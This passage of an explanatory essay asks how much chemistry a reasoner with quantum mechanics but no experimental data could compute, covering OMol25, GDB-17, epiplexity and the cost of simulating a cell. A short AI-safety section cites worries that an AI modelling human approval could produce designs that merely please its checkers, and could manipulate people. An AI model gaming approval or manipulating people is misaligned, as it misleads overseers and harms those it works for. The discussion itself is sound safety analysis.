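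Avoiding a fit to data reduces accuracy moderately. The fairest comparison for r²SCAN is B97M-V, which has similar ingredients. According to *Semi-Local Exchange-Correlation Approximations in Density Functional Theory* (2026), B97M-V has twelve parameters optimised on 1,095 data points. Its average error on GMTKN55 is about a quarter lower than r²SCAN's.

### Constants the equation needs

The electronic Schrödinger equation itself requires no measured constants. In atomic units, which set the electron's mass, its charge and the reduced Planck constant to 1, the Hamiltonian is

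H = −½ Σ ∇ᵢ² − Σ Z_A/r_iA + Σ 1/r_ij + Σ Z_A Z_B/R_AB

The terms of the electronic Hamiltonian are the kinetic energy of the electrons, their attraction to the nuclei, their repulsion from one another and the repulsion between nuclei. The nuclear charges Z are whole numbers, and the user chooses the number of electrons and the positions of the nuclei. Foster and colleagues could therefore pretrain Orbformer without any measured energies. Converting the results to kilocalories or ångströms requires measured constants, but comparing the strengths of two bonds doesn't.

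Simulating the motion of nuclei also requires the mass of each isotope, which has to be measured because the electronic equation doesn't supply it. If the nuclei move classically, their masses don't affect the average structure of a liquid at a given temperature, but they do affect how fast its molecules vibrate and diffuse. Replacing hydrogen with deuterium, which is twice as heavy, lowers the frequency of an O–H vibration by about 27%.

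Relativity adds one more constant, the speed of light, which is about 137.036 in atomic units and which no accepted theory predicts. Relativistic effects on the innermost electrons grow roughly as (Z/137)², which is 0.2% for carbon and 33% for gold, so they are mostly negligible in organic chemistry but matter for the chemistry of gold. OMol25 includes them through effective core potentials, which replace the inner electrons of heavy atoms and were fitted to relativistic calculations on single atoms. All these constants would fit on a few pages, and they contain no information about which molecules exist on Earth.

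### Molecules listed by rule

A program can also generate molecules from rules instead of taking them from a catalogue. The best-known example is GDB-17, which Jean-Louis Reymond's group at the University of Bern published in 2012. It lists 166 billion possible molecules with up to 17 atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulfur and the halogens, not counting hydrogen. The program started from abstract graphs, turned them into carbon skeletons, then varied the bonds and elements.

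Even these rules draw partly on laboratory experience, because the program discarded badly strained rings and chemical groups known to be unstable. The enumeration behind many of Skala's labels used looser rules. In principle, someone without laboratory experience could replace such filters by calculating which molecules fall apart, but doing this for 166 billion molecules would take an enormous amount of computing.

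A list of this kind contains almost no information about which molecules people use. Aspirin has 13 atoms besides hydrogen, so a complete list would include it, but nothing would distinguish it from the billions of others. Singling out one entry in GDB-17 takes about 37 bits of information, which a database of drugs provides for every molecule it contains.

Foster and colleagues chose the roughly 80 molecules in Orbformer's small pretraining set by hand, aiming to include all the common organic groups and the commonly studied compounds of lithium and boron. The selection reflects textbook chemistry but provides almost no information about biology, because its limit of 24 electrons excludes even glycine, the simplest amino acid, which has 40.

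### What a reader could learn about life and medicine

Nearly all the measured information in OMol25 is in the choice of structures. Anyone with the DFT program and 6.6 billion core-hours could recompute the energies and forces from the positions, charges and spins, but no amount of computing would recover the same selection of structures if the positions were lost. OMol25 is a practical case of Pérez-Guijarro's point that the choice of training inputs can convey advice even if the labels don't.

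A reader who knew physics but nothing about Earth could learn a lot from the choice of molecules. They would see about twenty side chains recurring on the same backbone in millions of fragments, nearly always in one of two mirror-image forms. Mirror-image molecules have exactly the same energy in these calculations, so the equation can't explain the preference, and a neutral enumeration would list both forms equally often. The reader would also find the bases of DNA and RNA, how they pair, and which molecules turn up in many pockets. The electrolytes would suggest that water is a common solvent and that people are interested in lithium.

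The reader could pick out likely drug targets by counting the DFT inputs from each pocket. An ordinary pocket contributed about three inputs with its own occupant, whereas each of the 32,833 pockets with binding data contributed about 140 more with other molecules. These additional inputs contain only the parts of the pocket nearest the molecule, so matching them to complete pockets would take some work, but the difference in counts is large. The drug-like molecules would also show which rings and chemical groups medicinal chemists favour.

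The pairings of drug and pocket would be much less informative. Inputs with randomly placed molecules outnumber those with a pocket's real ligand by about six to one, so finding a molecule in a pocket is weak evidence that it binds there. The energies wouldn't show whether it does, because they describe fragments with the atoms frozen in place. As Levine and colleagues note, predicting how strongly a molecule binds requires averaging over many arrangements.

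Biology on any larger scale is missing. No structure has more than 350 atoms, while a typical protein has thousands. Overlapping fragments might reveal short stretches of a protein chain, but not its full sequence, what it does or which organism it comes from. Levine and colleagues also held metal-containing proteins out of the training set for testing, so the training set lacks the haem iron that carries oxygen in blood. The positions and energies do not record diseases, doses, side effects or clinical trial results, so a reader might correctly guess that a molecule was a medicine without knowing what it treats.

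## What a reasoner without experimental data could compute

The reasoner in this section knows quantum mechanics and has a computer, but has never seen an experimental result. It is given the few constants that the equations need, including the masses of the nuclei and the speed of light. It also knows the methods that chemists use, from DFT to coupled cluster. It may use a density functional derived from exact conditions, or fit one to its own coupled cluster energies, but it may not use B3LYP, whose parameters were fitted to measurements. It has no list of the molecules and crystals that chemists have found or made. This section assumes a computing budget of 6.6 billion core-hours, the amount that went into OMol25.

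### Why keep a system ignorant?

The question comes up in AI safety, where some researchers have suggested building AI systems that know as little as possible about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of an AI system that designs a city's transit network. If the system has a good model of what people approve of, its design may look good mainly because it suits the people checking it, so their approval is weaker evidence that the trains will run well. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs, because a system that can predict human psychology is already close to one that can manipulate people, and a mistake in its goals could do more harm if those goals refer to human preferences.

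They admit that it isn't obvious how to put such a system to good use. Their examples of tasks that don't depend on humans are proving theorems and atomically precise manufacturing. The manufacturing would involve a lot of quantum chemistry, so it matters how much chemistry a system could do without the measured information hidden in existing training sets.

### The falling apple

In *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes an optimistic case for what pure thought can achieve. In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture of about four million bits, and a new one arrives every ten years. Humanity spends each decade analysing the latest picture and works out the physics of the world it shows. Much later, people solve that world's equivalent of protein folding, design molecules in simulation and trick one of its inhabitants into mixing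 them.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. He accepts that there is a theoretical limit, since one more bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But human scientists fall far short of that limit, which applies to an ideal reasoner using Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones.

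titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 that intelligence can't extract what the data don't contain. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force about ten billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. On a webcam they fall side by side and don't approach each other, which counts against the idea that masses attract. Henry Cavendish could measure the attraction only with a 160 kg ball and a delicate balance shielded from draughts. More footage doesn't help much either, because the two-thousandth frame adds almost nothing to what the earlier ones showed.

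titotal is right about the apple, although the reply takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would think the correct laws likely, and Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be under consideration. But the reasoner in this section already has the laws and doesn't need to find them. In its best form, then, the optimistic view is that the equation already fixes the behaviour of any given set of atoms, so no shortage of information stands in the way.

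But Solomonoff induction assumes unlimited computing power, which quantum chemists lack. The thinkers in Yudkowsky's story also have more advantages than it first appears. They have half a billion years, they read the other world's physics papers, and they send their designs to working laboratories.

### Locked in a room with the Hamiltonian

Laughlin and Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, take nearly the opposite view. They agree that one short equation with a handful of constants governs air, water, rocks and people. But they say that no computer, present or future, can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles, because the memory required grows exponentially with the number of particles. Approximate methods can handle larger systems, but Laughlin and Pines call them "art keyed to experiment" rather than deductions. Such methods therefore tend to be least reliable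 where experiments are scarce and nothing similar has been seen.

Laughlin and Pines also argue that large collections of particles follow rules of their own. Every crystal carries sound, whatever its atoms, because sound follows from the regular arrangement of the atoms. They write that someone "locked in a room with the system Hamiltonian" couldn't work out such rules without experiments. Their main example is the cuprates, copper compounds that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Experimenters found them by luck, and theorists still hadn't explained them when the paper was published.

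History gives this some support. Experimenters discovered superconductivity in 1911, and physicists had Schrödinger's equation from 1926, but they didn't explain superconductivity until 1957. Without the discovery, the explanation would presumably have taken longer.

However, Zhai and colleagues' calculation on FeMo-co shows that it is possible to go beyond the limit of ten particles, because real wavefunctions usually have structure that saves memory. Chan is fairly hopeful even about the cuprates. Calculations on simple models of them now give a good picture of the possible ground states, and Chan expects a tenfold gain in accuracy would settle most of the remaining questions about which has the lowest energy. But precise predictions of the temperature at which a material starts to superconduct are still a long way off.

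Theory has sometimes preceded experiment. In 2014 Defang Duan and colleagues used DFT to predict that a compound of hydrogen and sulfur would superconduct at around 200 K under about two million atmospheres, and the next year experimenters reported superconductivity at 203 K. But the theory of superconductivity they relied on grew out of decades of measurements, and Duan's team was predicting a new example of a known phenomenon, which is easier than predicting an unknown one.

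The reasoner also benefits if collective behaviour doesn't depend on atomic details. Any potential that produces a crystal, however crude, will produce sound in it. Some general rules should therefore appear even in inaccurate simulations, provided that the simulations are large enough and the reasoner thinks to look. Laughlin and Pines are most convincing about materials in which several kinds of order have nearly the same energy, because a small error can then change which order is predicted to have the lowest energy.

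### Labels add computation, not facts

The reasoner can make its own labels by running reference calculations. In one sense this gives it nothing new. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of some data x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. For any program f that transforms the data,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a fixed constant. If x is a list of molecules and f is a DFT program, a million computed energies contain hardly more information than the list and the program together.

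That definition ignores how long the program takes to run. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess by playing only against itself. The rules and the training program are short, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains almost no information. Yet its weights take up megabytes, and nobody could play that well from reading the rules. The paper proposes a measure called epiplexity, roughly the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

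The researchers tested the idea on rows of 64 black or white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They ran three such rules for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models learned rule 15 almost immediately because its patterns are simple. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random to them. They kept improving with training on rule 54, which had the highest epiplexity.

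All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so the computation spent producing data doesn't determine how much a network can learn from it. Molecular energies seem to resemble rule 54, since UMA's errors fell steadily with more data and larger networks. Labels for a spin glass might be closer to rule 30. For the hardest families of systems, the theorem on learning from data implies that the reasoner couldn't compute the labels in any reasonable time.

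A trained potential therefore gives the reasoner computed information, which follows from the laws of physics but takes work to obtain, like the billionth digit of π. Empirical information, like a stranger's phone number, can't be calculated. Chemists on another planet would calculate the same bond length for nitrogen as chemists on Earth but would have a different list of medicines.

### Choosing what to compute

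The reasoner needs molecules to label, and it can list every possible small one. Running DFT on all 166 billion molecules in GDB-17, at OMol25's average time per label, would take about 1,200 times as much computing as OMol25 did. But a surrogate as fast as UMA-S-1.2 could evaluate each molecule once in about 100 processor-years. Relaxing each one to a stable shape might take a hundred times longer, which is still feasible with a few thousand processors. The reasoner could train the surrogate on a small sample of the list and use active learning to find molecules the sample covers poorly.

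Crystals are harder because there are 1.8 million ways to choose four elements from the first 83. The computing used for OMol25 would cover about 76 structures for each choice, and each choice also allows different proportions and arrangements. A chemist would skip most of these combinations from experience. The reasoner wouldn't know to favour iron over technetium, a radioactive element that hardly occurs on Earth. As Laughlin and Pines note, their equation leaves out gravity and nuclear forces, so it can't be used to predict how common each element is.

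A reasoner could not list every possible protein, because a chain of 300 amino acids, with 20 choices for each, has about 10³⁹⁰ possible sequences.

The reasoner may also want to work backwards, from a useful property to a molecule that has it, which can be much harder. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells, hid some of the starting cells, and trained a network to predict the result. The computing needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network had to try every combination. Chemistry is usually easier than rule 30 because similar molecules tend to have similar properties, but being able to compute the properties of any given molecule still doesn't guarantee being able to design one.

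### Judging an approximation without a laboratory

Chan suggests asking whether an approximate method can be improved step by step, whether it still gives meaningful energies for very large systems, and how its computing time grows with size and accuracy. The reasoner can answer all of these questions with mathematics and test calculations. For a difficult molecule, it can also search many starting states for the lowest energy, as Zhai and colleagues did for FeMo-co.

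Chan concedes that no formal theory gives the errors of these methods, though chemists have a lot of empirical understanding of when they work. Much of that understanding comes from comparing fast calculations with slower, more accurate ones, so the reasoner could rebuild it without experimental data. It could solve thousands of small molecules almost exactly, run every faster method on them and record the failures, which would replace a good part of what Laughlin and Pines call art. It would soon find, for instance, that coupled cluster works poorly for stretched nitrogen molecules.

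The exact tests wouldn't help with behaviour that appears only in large collections of atoms, because they would be too small to contain it. The reasoner would have to compare approximate methods with one another, and these can disagree, as they do for dense hydrogen. A chemist in that position looks for a measurement. Chan describes chemical simulation as "adding the next chapter to an ongoing story", because experiments have usually ruled out most of the wrong answers before anyone starts computing.

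Without such help, uncertainties multiply. If a project has ten stages and the reasoner can't decide between two answers at each, it has 1,024 combinations to follow.

### From a microsecond to a living cell

Suppose that the reasoner succeeds and has an accurate potential as fast as UMA-S-1.2, which runs 24 steps a second for 1,000 atoms. In steps of one femtosecond, a microsecond takes 10⁹ steps:

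10⁹ steps ÷ 24 steps per second ≈ 4.2 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.3 years

That is for one graphics processor. A full second of simulated time would take a million times longer. A human cell has about 10¹⁴ atoms, which is 10¹¹ times as many, so if computing time grows in proportion to the number of atoms, one second of a cell takes

1.3 × 10⁶ years × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁷ processor-years

| System | Atoms | Simulated time | Processor-years |
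|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecule in water | 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 1.3 |
| Small protein in water | 10,000 | 1 millisecond | 13,000 |
| Bacterium | 10¹¹ | 1 second | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Human cell | 10¹⁴ | 1 second | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |

The reasoner would need 1.3 × 10¹⁷ processors to simulate the cell in a year. At about 700 watts each, they would use roughly 500 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

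Even that many processors wouldn't be enough, because each step can't start until the one before it finishes. If each processor handled only 100 atoms, at 53 steps a second, and exchanged data with the others instantly, simulating one second would still take about 600,000 years.

Assuming linear growth also underestimates the computing time a little. UMA-S-1.2 slows down about eighteenfold, not tenfold, as the system grows from 1,000 to 10,000 atoms. Wood and colleagues also measured its speed on a material in which each atom has about 50 neighbours within 6 Å, compared with about 90 in liquid water, which makes up most of a cell.

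Fortunately, few questions require following every atom for a whole second. Take a reaction with a free-energy barrier of 20 kcal/mol. A standard formula, transition state theory, gives its rate:

k = (k_B T / h) e^(−ΔG/RT)

Here ΔG is the barrier, T is the temperature, R is the gas constant, and k_B and h are Boltzmann's and Planck's constants. At room temperature the molecule reacts after about 70 seconds on average, so simulating it until it reacts would take about 7 × 10¹⁶ steps. But to use the formula for a small molecule, the reasoner needs only the energies and vibrations of the starting shape and the transition state, which it can find in perhaps a few thousand evaluations.

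### Taking fewer steps

In a liquid or a protein, a single transition state is not enough, so the simulation has to sample many arrangements. Enhanced sampling speeds this up by adding an artificial energy B(s) that pushes the system along a chosen coordinate s, such as the distance between a drug and its pocket. Multiplying the weight of each snapshot by e^(B/k_BT) afterwards removes the effect of the push from the averages. Chan mentions enhanced sampling as one way to make drug-binding calculations practical.

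The method needs a potential that is accurate for the rare, strained arrangements it visits, so the training set must include labels for them. The reasoner also has to choose s well. If a loop of the protein must open before the drug can enter, and s measures only the drug's distance, the result may appear to have converged and still be wrong. A program can learn a better coordinate from simulations in which the drug enters, but the reasoner has no such simulations at the start, so it would have to alternate between improving the coordinate and improving the simulations. Even then, the corrected averages show how tightly the drug binds, but not directly how long binding takes.

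A coarser model instead replaces each group of atoms with a single bead. If R stands for the positions of the beads and r for those of the atoms, the exact energy of the coarse model is

W(R) = −k_BT ln ∫ e^(−V(r)/k_BT) dr

where V is the atomic energy and the integral covers every arrangement of atoms that puts the beads at R. W is a free energy and changes with temperature. Its slope gives the average force on each bead over all those hidden arrangements, so a single DFT label isn't enough to train the model. The reasoner would have to train it on long simulations with the atomic potential, and the coarse model would inherit any errors in that potential.

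Chemists often avoid these long simulations by using measurements. Martini, a popular coarse model for membranes and proteins, was fitted partly to data on how small molecules divide between oil and water. The reasoner would have to compute that division.

If each bead stands for ten atoms and each step covers 20 femtoseconds, the coarse model cuts the computation by a factor of 200. Replacing the neural network with simple formulas might cut it by another factor of about 60, judging by the timings for naphthalene. Simulating one second of a human cell would still take about 10¹³ processor-years. A practical model of a whole cell has to leave out positions almost entirely and track how many copies of each molecule are present and how fast they react. The reasoner could compute many of those rates one reaction at a time, but only if it knew which molecules a cell contains.

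### Which matter exists

A potential predicts what any given arrangement of atoms will do, but not which arrangements occur in nature. Before the cell simulation can start, someone must supply the positions of 10¹⁴ atoms, including the order of the bases in the DNA. The human genome has about three billion bases, or 0.8 gigabytes at two bits each, and the equation allows any other order just as well.

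*Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity* illustrates the same gap with life's preference for one mirror-image form of amino acids. The article draws on the physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* and stresses that obeying a law is not the same as being determined by it. Quantum mechanics alone doesn't determine which form life uses, even though biology obeys it.

The reasoner could work out which small molecules and crystals are stable, including water, quartz and all the amino acids. It might also realise that a long chain with several kinds of side group could store information. But it couldn't tell which sequences evolved on Earth, what illnesses people have or which protein a drug should block.

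Finzi and colleagues remark that if a large enough computer could simulate the processes behind natural data precisely enough, computed data could replace all natural data. For life on Earth, though, the simulation would have to start from the state of the early planet, which is itself empirical information. Chance events would also make each run turn out differently. An unlimited computer would produce a great many possible biologies, and the reasoner couldn't tell which one was real.

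A very small amount of empirical information would help the reasoner enormously. Suppose someone asks it for a molecule that binds to a particular protein of 300 amino acids. The request has to include the protein's sequence, which takes about 1,300 bits to specify among 10³⁹⁰ possibilities. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that even abstract tasks reveal something about the people who set them, and this one would reveal much more. The reasoner would learn a real protein sequence and that someone wants to interfere with that protein, so it couldn't do this work and remain completely ignorant of biology.
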